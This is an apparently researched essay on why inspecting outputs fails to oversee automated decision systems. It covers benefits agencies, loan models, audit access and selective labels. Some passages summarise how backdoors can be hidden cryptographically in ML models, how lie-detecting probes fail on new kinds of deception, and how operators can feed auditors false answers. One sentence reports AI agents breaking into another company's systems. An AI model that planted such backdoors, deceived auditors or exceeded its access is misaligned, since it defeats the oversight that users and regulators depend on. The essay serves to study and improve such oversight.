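# The limits of overseeing automated decision systems by inspecting their outputs

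## What output inspection is and what it is expected to do

Public agencies, banks, insurers and courts use software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a loan and which defendants wait for trial at home. A common way to oversee this software is output inspection, which means judging a system by examining its outputs without examining how it produced them. An official may approve each decision before it is sent, a supervisor may read a batch of finished files, or an outside examiner may submit invented applications and study the responses.

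An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or carries out decisions. It can be a fixed rule (refuse anyone with savings above the limit), a model that has learned patterns from past cases, or an AI agent, a program that typically uses a language model to work through a task in many steps without a person specifying each one. Canada's federal directive is similarly broad, covering anything from deterministic rules to advanced AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, covers the same range in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

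An output is whatever the system delivers, whether a decision, a score, a text or an action. Scores and recommendations count even when an official signs the final decision, because the official may simply follow them. The EDPS cites Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 deployed a tool to classify people as being at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. This is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, or to miss what the system did not flag.

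Suppose a benefits agency has a system that decides 1,000,000 claims a year and gets 1% of them, or 10,000, wrong. The agency employs ten reviewers, the people who check outputs, and each can check 6,000 cases a year. That is about 27 every working day, or roughly a quarter of an hour per case. Together they cover 60,000 cases, or 6% of the total. If the agency picks those cases at random, the reviewers will see about 600 of the wrong decisions, and about 9,400 will go unchecked. Checking every claim at the same pace would take 167 reviewers. The example assumes that each claim has a ground truth, a correct answer to compare the output with, and that a reviewer can find it in the time available. These assumptions often don't hold for real claims.

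### Case review, sampled review and audit

In case review, a person checks a single output and may change it, usually before it takes effect. A loan officer who checks a computer's refusal before the bank posts it is doing case review. So is a judge who reads a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, which is the example Green (2022) uses to explain human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. If the reviewer replaces the system's output with a different one, the change is called an override. In the newest form of case review, the reviewer is an ordinary user of the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes AI agents that stop partway through a task and ask the user to approve the next step.

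In sampled review, a person checks some outputs, chosen at random or by risk, and draws conclusions about the rest. This usually happens after the fact. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a defined sample rate for decision logs, such as 10% of the total. It also recommends that the sample include different kinds of outcome, since a reviewer who reads only refusals will never see a claim that the system paid but should have refused. For the benefits agency, 10% means 100,000 files, but its ten reviewers can read only 60,000 even if they do nothing else.

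An audit is an examination of a system against a stated standard by someone other than the operator's own reviewers, where the operator is the organisation that runs the system. An auditor might submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the answers, or take a year of decisions and compare refusal rates between districts. The first test requires only black-box access, which is permission to submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access is permission to examine the system's code, parameters and internal computations. An audit with white-box access can go well beyond output inspection, so a reader can infer little from the word "audit" alone about how deeply the auditor examined the system.

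If the ten reviewers spend the year on case review, they can stop about 600 wrong decisions before anyone is harmed. Checking a random sample of finished cases instead would let them correct the same 600 only after the harm is done, but they would also learn the system's error rate quite precisely. Case review would give them that estimate too if the agency picked the cases at random. However, agencies have good reasons to send reviewers the doubtful cases, and the error rate among those cases doesn't match the rate among all cases.

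### Detecting errors and controlling behaviour

Even if the reviewers find all 600 errors in their 60,000 files and the agency corrects every one, the system still gets 1% of claims wrong and will produce another 10,000 errors next year. The reviewers have detected errors and repaired some decisions, but they have not controlled the system's behaviour. That would require changing what the system produces or reliably stopping its bad outputs from taking effect.

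Laws and company policies tend to call both aims "human oversight". Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, try to distinguish them. They reserve the word control for operational measures taken before or while a system runs to prevent failures, such as hard limits in the code or a person who can halt the process. Oversight, in their usage, either comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance. It detects failures, remedies them, or gives an organisation a reason to avoid them next time. Oversight can also help to prevent harm, but only by triggering a control. For example, an alarm that flags an odd payment helps only if a person can still block the payment.

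Case review does not fit neatly on either side of this distinction, as Manheim and Homewood show with the example of a factory. A machine makes products and a human inspector throws out the defective ones. The inspector oversees the machine from outside if the system's boundary is drawn around the machine alone, but is part of the production line's quality control if the boundary includes both. Manheim and Homewood let management choose the boundary, provided it documents the choice. For the benefits agency, including the reviewer is more useful because it shows which claims the control covers. The software and reviewer together control the outcome of the 60,000 claims that a reviewer sees before the letter goes out. No reviewer is involved in the other 940,000 claims, wherever the agency draws the boundary.

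Even within those 60,000 cases, the degree of human control varies. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to classify the ways a person can take part in a machine's work. One example is a car's route planner, which may offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver throughout about when to leave, where to stop and what to avoid. A driver offered only one route can reject it but can't change it. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring, though they grant that the power to stop the machine can still be a crucial safety role. Many approval screens work the same way. A benefits reviewer who can only click "approve" or "hold" can't override the system in the proper sense, because someone or something else has to produce the right answer.

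Inspection can still be useful after the event. Banks catch some fraud only once the money has moved, but can still reverse the transfer. When nobody can undo the harm, Manheim and Homewood see three remaining benefits: managers who expect scrutiny take more care beforehand, the organisation can avoid repeating the failure, and other firms get a warning. All of these depend on somebody acting on the finding. When nothing better is available, they suggest a rough measure that multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If the agency's reviewers cover 6% of claims and notice half of the errors in front of them, and the agency then fixes four in five of those, the result is 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.024, or 240 of its 10,000 errors repaired. (The 6% comes from the example; the other two rates are illustrative.) A low rate at any stage keeps the product low, so an agency cannot make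 up for inattentive reviewers by writing a better appeals procedure.

### Why organisations rely on it

Output inspection requires very little access or technical expertise. An agency that bought its system from a vendor may have no right to see the code and no staff who could read it, but it always has the decisions. The method also works on different kinds of software. A reviewer can check that a claimant got the right amount whether a ten-line rule or a neural network produced the figure.

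Manheim and Homewood hold that people can oversee a system only if they sufficiently understand its design, how its parts interact, and its inputs and outputs. That requirement seems too strong for arithmetical mistakes, since a reviewer with the payslips can see that a total is wrong. It is much more convincing for errors that do not show in the file, such as a data feed dropping a claimant's second child. New logic in a software update can also make reviewers' earlier training obsolete, so the EDPS checklist has organisations re-evaluate their oversight procedures with every update.

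Inspection is also expected to make someone responsible for each decision. A person who signs a decision can explain it, hear an objection and take the blame, and can also notice that a case is unusual. Green, who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight, describes their aim as combining the accuracy and consistency of an algorithm with the discretion of a human official. He objects that such policies let vendors and agencies shift accountability onto front-line staff. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the same worry: the person in the loop absorbs the blame, as the front of a car absorbs a crash, and the faulty system stays in service. At the benefits agency, a reviewer who had fifteen minutes for a file and approved a wrong refusal would have to answer for a mistake that somebody wrote into the rules years earlier. The objection shows that a signature can satisfy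 an organisation's need for a responsible person whether or not the signer could have caught anything, though it doesn't show that inspection misses errors.

### Two early doubts

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named the field of cybernetics, raised the basic difficulty long before agencies had software of this kind. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine must stay under human command because humans built it. He granted that we may well be able to understand anything a machine does, but argued that we might understand it only long after the machine has finished, when criticism is of no use. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work.

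Wiener's second point, which is quoted less often, was that the power to intervene is not enough without the information needed to know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but send back no sense of position, so the patient cannot stand. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its off switch works throughout, but the owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener was thinking partly of machines that learn, and he reported that checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. But the bottle factory example does not depend on learning, and the argument applies just as well to a fixed benefits rule with a mistake in it.

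In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge turned from Wiener's worry about the machine's pace to the person left watching it. Designers who think operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, including checking that the automation works. People do this badly. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

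Bainbridge's deeper objection is to using human judgement as the standard for checking the computer. The plant installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The person monitoring it therefore can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to accept or reject them. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

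The half-hour limit comes from watching a display on which almost nothing happens, so it should not be applied to a reviewer of benefit files, who has a new case every quarter of an hour. But errors are rare in both settings. With a 1% error rate, each of the agency's ten reviewers meets about 60 wrong decisions a year, roughly one every four working days, between long runs of correct ones. The objection about comparison is weaker here than in a power station, at least for claims where the reviewer can look up the law and redo the calculation. It is stronger where the system predicts something, such as the risk of fraud, that no reviewer could work out from the file. Later experiments on reviewers support much of the general worry, and Mitchell and colleagues extend it to AI agents, whose steps come faster than users can meaningfully review. They report that users who face one approval prompt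 after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. In their view, reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and relying on the agent weakens the skills that a reviewer needs.

### Scale, latency, opacity and adaptation

The difficulties of inspecting outputs go by four names. Wiener and Bainbridge described some of these difficulties, and two others arise because modern systems are large and because inspection itself provokes a response.

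Scale is the gap between the number of outputs and the number that people can check. For the benefits agency, this gap is 940,000 claims a year.

Latency is the time between an output taking effect and someone being able to stop or reverse it. If the agency wrongly stops a payment in March and a reviewer opens the file in June, the claimant has gone three months without the money. If the claimant was evicted during those months, paying the arrears does not reverse the eviction.

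Opacity means that an inspector cannot follow how an input led to an output. A reviewer may see a refusal and every document in the file and still not know which documents were decisive.

Adaptation occurs when inspection changes what a system or its operator shows inspectors. If the agency's managers know which district the auditors visit each autumn, they can put their best staff there before the visit.

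## Deciding what a set of outputs can prove about a system

Suppose the agency's ten reviewers check 60,000 claims, make no mistakes, and find that the system decided every one correctly. They still need a further assumption to conclude anything about the other 940,000, because a system that decides every inspected claim correctly could still decide any of the others incorrectly.

### Many rules fit the same cases

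A claim form with 30 yes/no questions can be filled in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. If the agency inspected a million decisions, each on a different set of answers, it would cover 0.093% of the possibilities. The system could pay or refuse each of the remaining 1,072,741,824, so the number of rules that agree with every inspected decision is 2 to the power of 1,072,741,824. These include a rule that applies the benefits law correctly to every claim and a rule that applies it correctly to the inspected million but refuses everyone else.

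Real systems are usually more regular than this. Many combinations of answers never occur, and nobody writes a rule with a billion arbitrary exceptions. Most systems treat similar claims similarly, so an inspector can learn something about a claim by inspecting others like it. But a milder version of the problem occurs in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that one training process can produce many models that score equally well on test data and then behave very differently in use, with examples from medical imaging, language processing, the prediction of patients' risks and other fields. An agency that tries two models on last year's files and finds both 99% accurate can't tell from the scores which one will do better next year.

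A single unlawful refusal proves that a system can refuse unlawfully, but no number of lawful decisions can rule that out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues similarly that testers who have only inputs and outputs cannot use a finite number of queries to guarantee anything about the system's other answers unless they add assumptions.

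### The assumptions behind a generalisation

The usual solution is to sample at random. If the agency picks its 60,000 claims this way, the error rate in the sample will be close to the rate among all million, whatever rule the system follows (how close depends on the sample's size). The billion possible forms no longer matter, because the inspector is checking only the kinds of claims that people really make. However, the error rate is an average, so it can hide a rare fault. If the system mishandles one unusual kind of foreign pension, and ten claimants a year have one, each of their claims has a 94% chance of falling outside the sample. The reviewers then have about a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) of missing all ten.

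The sample stops being random as soon as something other than chance affects which cases the inspector sees. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that auditors must normally use records of the tool's past use and may not infer a candidate's missing race or sex, so candidates who left those boxes blank drop out of the calculation. An audit may also leave out particular periods, as long as someone discloses the choice. The resulting figure could be wrong for the applicants as a whole even if it is accurate for the candidates who remain.

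Even a random sample of this year's claims describes next year's only if the claims stay much the same. If a large factory closes, the agency may receive thousands of claims involving redundancy pay, which its reviewers had hardly seen. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses the example of a self-driving car that was tested in very little snow and sold to someone who lives where it snows constantly. If two cars behaved identically except in snow, where only one was safe, testers who never encountered snow would get the same results from both and couldn't tell which one was safe.

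Srivastava turns this into a formula. Let ε be the share of snowy trips in the tests, δ their share in real use, m the number of randomly drawn test trips, and L the difference in expected harm between snowy and other trips, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then no method of estimating the real risk from the test results can guarantee an average error below (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. With 1,000 test trips, snow on one trip in 10,000, a buyer who meets it on half of all trips, and L = 1, this bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 11 percentage points. Testers could look for snow deliberately only if they knew it mattered, and with a benefits system the equivalent of snow may be a combination of circumstances that nobody has thought of.

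The inspector also has to assume that the system hasn't changed since the sample was taken. After a software update, a new cut-off score or a fault in a data feed, last month's sample is evidence only of how the system worked before. An agency that rents a language model from a supplier may not know that the supplier has revised it. The inspector must also assume that the system treats inspected cases like all others, but operators can prevent this by answering auditors differently.

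### Faults that someone has hidden on purpose

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines how well a dishonest builder could hide a fault from someone who is looking for it. In one example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor, a secret way to make the model give a chosen answer. It can then sell customers a way to get their loans approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the amount they request. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it as accurate as the firm promised.

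One of their constructions works on any model. It uses a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The firm adds a step to the model that reads one part of each application as a message and another part as the message's signature. If the signature is valid, the added step sets the answer. Otherwise, as with ordinary applications, the original model decides. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. An inspector who could read the code might well notice the extra step, because this construction does not disguise it.

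Their other main construction also hides the backdoor from white-box inspectors. It applies to a learning method called random Fourier features, which begins by drawing random numbers and produces a neural network with one hidden layer. The firm follows the method faithfully on the bank's own data, but draws the numbers from a doctored source that no efficient program can distinguish from a genuine one. Even with all the network's parameters and all the training data, the bank has no efficient way to tell a clean model from a doctored one. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The drawback for the attacker is that anyone who sees one application that uses the backdoor can use it on any other application.

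These theorems show what a malicious trainer could do. They give no reason to think that a model trained by honest people has a backdoor, and they don't estimate how many backdoored models are in service. Ordinary mistakes can still be found by inspecting outputs. The agency's 10,000 wrong decisions a year will show up in any decent sample, whereas a backdoored model has to be as accurate as a clean one on normal cases, or testing would expose the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. Most networks in practical use are trained much further after their random start, and how well that kind of backdoor could survive the training is an open question.

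Two later papers narrow the threat further. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. If those examples are enough to teach the model a secret condition, a defender who has the model's parameters and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the condition by running the same training procedure. But an agency that suspects nothing will not have those examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that users can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it and with only black-box access. The method works only when the correct answers have certain mathematical properties, so it does not suit every task.

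### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Tests can also miss a fault that nobody meant to hide. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a tube that shows up on a chest X-ray. Software that learns from such images can therefore score well by detecting the tube instead of the collapse. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports experiments on two public collections of chest X-rays in which performance got worse once the researchers excluded images with drains. Patients without drains most need the software to work, since their collapsed lungs may not have been found yet. A radiologist who compares the software's answers with the true diagnoses will rightly mark the cases with drains as correct, and nothing in those answers will show that the software detected the tube instead of the collapse.

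Testing the software on images from a different source can also fail to expose its reliance on shortcuts. According to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models said to detect COVID-19 from X-rays owed most of their performance to shortcuts that may also be present in outside test sets.

Removing the evidence that the system is supposed to use is more informative. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) gave several AI models multiple-choice medical questions with and without the accompanying images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.89 with the images and 67.56 without them. The images made a difference, but a model that scores 67.56 without them must be getting much of its score from the wording of the questions and some from guessing, so the higher score is weak evidence that it can read an X-ray.

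Tests like this need only black-box access and some idea of which cue to remove. Staff at the benefits agency, for example, might have routinely attached a note to claims they had already decided to pay. A system trained on those files could learn to pay claims that have notes. It would do very well on old files and badly on new claims, which arrive without notes. A reviewer could test for this by deleting the notes from some old files and running them again, but would have little reason to try without knowing about the staff's habit.

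### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues think auditors need more than inputs and outputs. An auditor with only this black-box access can't examine a system's parts separately. If a chatbot declines a dangerous request, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its reply, in which case the model would be dangerous without the filter. With white-box access, which includes the model's internals, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, and can retrain the model slightly to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

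Casper and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. Black-box testers can collect conversations and look for signs of this. If a white-box auditor finds that nothing in the model's internal state distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence against tailoring than finding no signs of it in the conversations.

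Cen and Alur ask what an auditor can do without querying the finished model. They consider access to the training data, to the training procedure, and to the model's design without its learned parameters. None of these is enough to establish how the system behaves, because the same data or design can lead to many different models. Querying the finished model, known as black-box access, tests the system that will decide people's cases. It also lets auditors try situations that haven't happened yet, exposes fewer trade secrets, and allows auditors to reuse a test when the developer changes the model's design. Cen and Alur therefore call it the necessary minimum. They concede that it isn't always sufficient, since outputs don't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

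The two papers contradict each other less than their supporters might think, because something can be both necessary and insufficient. They do disagree about how far to trust the system's answers. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. This seems too strong, because it holds only if the auditor queries the same model that the public gets and the operator passes on its real answers.

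Later work that Cen co-wrote supports the objection. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer who answers some of an auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input. They trained small networks to act as auditors with varying amounts of access, and scored how well the networks separated honest answers from false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks that saw only the model's yes/no predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they made. Access to the model's raw scores and all its internal layers raised the average to roughly 0.7.

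In another experiment in the same paper, access made little difference. The simulated auditors estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's network was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is calculated from outputs alone. Both experiments used small artificial models with five input features, so the exact figures won't carry over to a real system. Still, an auditor who wants to know whether the agency's system refuses more claims in one district than another should probably ask for more cases before asking for the code.

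### What the inside of a model can reveal

Interpretability research studies what a model's internal computations represent. One of its tools is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a particular property from those computations. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies in four language models with public parameters. In the training examples, the model had either been instructed to deceive or been free to answer truthfully. Probes without access to any internal layer averaged 0.90 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1 when trained on 3,000 exchanges. Probes that also had access to one internal layer averaged 0.92 with only 100 exchanges and 0.98 with 3,000.

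The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on new ones. On one new kind, in which a model chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the probe for Meta's Llama model scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Extra training data tended to make performance on new kinds slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which is absent when a model misleads people for some other reason. An auditor cannot list every such reason in advance, so a good score on known kinds of lie is only weak evidence that a probe will detect others.

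Goyal and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from an auditing game in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with access to the parameters and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team could also search the training data, it is hard to say how much access to the model's internals helped. On the evidence so far, auditors can use interpretability to check for a specific property they have examples of and to help decide where to look next. They cannot yet use it to rule out undescribed faults in a large model.

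### Logs, documents and the price of access

Logs can show how a system produced an output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists what an organisation that uses someone else's model can normally keep, including the prompts in force, the documents the system retrieved and a record of each action an AI agent took. An agent may produce a good letter after opening forty files it had no legitimate reason to open. The letter would pass case review, and only the log would show that the agent had opened those files.

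The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) points out in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* that aircraft carry recorders so that engineers can work backwards from a crash, and that language models have no equivalent. Investigators may establish that a model's output contributed to a disaster without being sure which instructions or internal states produced it. Good logs show the instructions but not the internal states, and they are no help if the operator did not keep them or will not share them. *AI Forensics* treats an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box investigator.

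Documentation helps auditors see what people decided when they built the system. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017 Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021. Someone studying the feed from outside would have had to infer the weighting from a great many posts, while an auditor with the design documents could have asked about it at the start. But documents describe the system its developers meant to build, so someone still has to check that it works that way.

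Companies worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends black-box access as a minimum and deeper access for greater assurance, but accepts that deeper access creates risks of leaks, theft and sabotage. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that AI companies are becoming more restrictive as they compete. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely without copying the model, or having them work in a secure room on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Legal duties of confidentiality, like those that bind financial auditors, would cover what the auditors learn. Black-box access also carries risks. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and copy models.

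The label given to an investigator's access can also be misleading. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Although they worked inside the company, they could not query the main model involved, so for that model they lacked the access that Cen and Alur call the minimum.

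### Whether explanations help reviewers

The agency's reviewers have fifteen minutes per file and no use for a model's parameters. An easier way to address opacity is to have the system attach its reasons to each decision. But those reasons are also outputs, and they may be wrong. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions.

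Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors have mostly had disappointing results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants accepted correct AI advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations slightly improved people's decisions overall, but they did so by leading people to accept more of the correct advice.

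This distinction matters a lot for an agency with few errors. Of the 60,000 files its reviewers see, 59,400 are right and 600 are wrong. At the experiment's rates, explanations would prevent reviewers from overriding about 2,800 correct decisions, but the reviewers would catch about 226 errors instead of 240. Trained officials would surely override far fewer correct decisions than these participants did, so the numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect. A manager who looked at overall accuracy would call the explanations a success, even though the reviewers were no better at catching errors, which is what the agency hired them to do.

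The type of explanation may make some difference. Earlier studies had found that fluent summaries could mislead readers. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, used explanations that picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and showed how they led to the system's verdict or affected its certainty. Participants did not follow wrong advice more often than people who got no explanation. This is reassuring, but it is not an improvement in catching errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiment, adds that participants found the explanations more helpful than having none, so their opinion is a poor guide to whether explanations reduce mistakes. *Show me the evidence* also warns that a system could mislead people very effectively by quoting real evidence selectively.

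*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) offers a possible reason why explanations do so little. Its participants also valued the explanations, but these had no significant effect on how often they accepted the system's recommendations or how confident they felt. Eye tracking showed their attention moving to the explanation and away from the shift plan they needed to check. A benefits reviewer who does the same will spend part of the fifteen minutes reading why the system refused the claim, which leaves less time for the payslips.

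## Establishing whether an output was right

The benefits agency's reviewers can often use the law and a claimant's payslips to work out what the claimant should have received. Many inspectors have no known correct answer to compare an output with, and more time or better explanations would not give them one.

### Outcomes that a refusal prevents

A lender learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it approves the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same gap in bail hearings, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. The recorded outcomes, called labels, are selective because earlier decisions determine which cases get one.

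Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. The lender approves 600, of whom 60 default, and refuses 400. Let x be the number of refused applicants who would have repaid.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Refused | x | 400 − x | 400 |

Since x could be anything from 0 to 400, most of the rates an inspector might want can vary widely.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
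|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Approved borrowers who default | 60 / 600 | 10% |
| Refusals that were mistakes | x / 400 | 0% to 100% |
| Reliable applicants refused | x / (540 + x) | 0% to 43% |
| Defaulters approved | 60 / (460 − x) | 13% to 100% |
| All decisions that were wrong | (60 + x) / 1,000 | 6% to 46% |

The lender can compute only the first two. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states more generally that, without further assumptions, the available data cannot determine a model's average error or any difference between groups that depends on the true outcome.

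Data from one lender suggest how much can be missing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studies Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 loans Monedo approved normally, 39% defaulted, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind. It also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused, and 66% of those loans defaulted. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random group was typical of all applicants, 73% to 84% of the people Monedo refused would have defaulted and the rest would have repaid.

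Testing a new lending model on past borrowers can be misleading. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a model's bad-loan rate appeared to be about 1.4% when they tested it on applicants the lender had already accepted, but it was about 21% when they tested it on applicants as a whole.

Child welfare agencies have the same problem as banks and courts. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that they observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the families they decide to investigate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in diagnostic testing, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation. The benefits agency would also have this problem if it used a system to choose which claims to investigate for fraud, since it would rarely discover fraud in the claims it didn't investigate.

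### Measuring the wrong thing

Sometimes an inspector has an outcome for everyone, but it is only a measurable stand-in for what people want to know. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that American health systems use to find patients who need extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program calculates a risk score from a year of insurance claims, without using the patient's race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors to consider for enrolment.

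The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then simulated removing this gap at the cut-off by replacing healthier White patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

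The program predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Its scores would have looked fine to an inspector who checked them against the next year's bills, because Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%). But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the difference in cost could be due to barriers to getting care, mistrust of the health system or discrimination by doctors.

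Doctors who reviewed the cases corrected very little of this. Of the patients who ended up in the program, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random from groups of patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the gap between these two figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it and the researchers predicted a combination of health and cost instead, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. However, this would tend to make Black patients look healthier than they were, so it probably didn't create the gap.

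A proxy can also have selective labels, meaning that it is observed for only some cases. Courts often use re-arrest as a proxy for whether a defendant will commit a crime. Re-arrest depends partly on which people the police watch most closely, and courts see it only for defendants they have released.

### Faults that no single file shows

A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen the problem at the hospital. It appeared only when researchers compared thousands of patients.

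Suppose the law allows a benefits agency to refuse a claim when a document arrives late, but does not require it to. In each of two districts, 2,000 claimants send a document late. The system refuses 600 of them in the north and 200 in the south. Each of the 800 files contains a late document and a lawful refusal, so a reviewer could read them all without finding a mistake, even though the refusal rate is 30% in the north and 10% in the south.

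These rates are easy to calculate, and some laws require audits that compare them. Because they don't depend on the true outcomes, an inspector can estimate them directly even when labels are selective, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out. A difference between the rates is harder to interpret. If documents in the north arrived three months late and those in the south only three days late, the reviewer would need to compare claims with similar delays. A lender that wants to know how often it refuses reliable applicants in each group needs a value of x for each group, and it has neither value.

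Good averages can hide serious errors. Suppose two districts each receive 1,000 claims, 200 of them from ineligible people. In the east district, the system refuses exactly those 200. In the west district, it refuses 100 of them and 100 eligible people, and pays the remaining 100 ineligible people. Both districts have a refusal rate of 20%, so comparing the rates would not reveal that 100 people in the west have lost money they were entitled to. Case review is better here because a reviewer can find those people by reading their files.

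The agency's overall accuracy of 99% has a similar weakness, because an underpayment of a few pounds and the loss of a year's income each count as one error.

### When experts disagree

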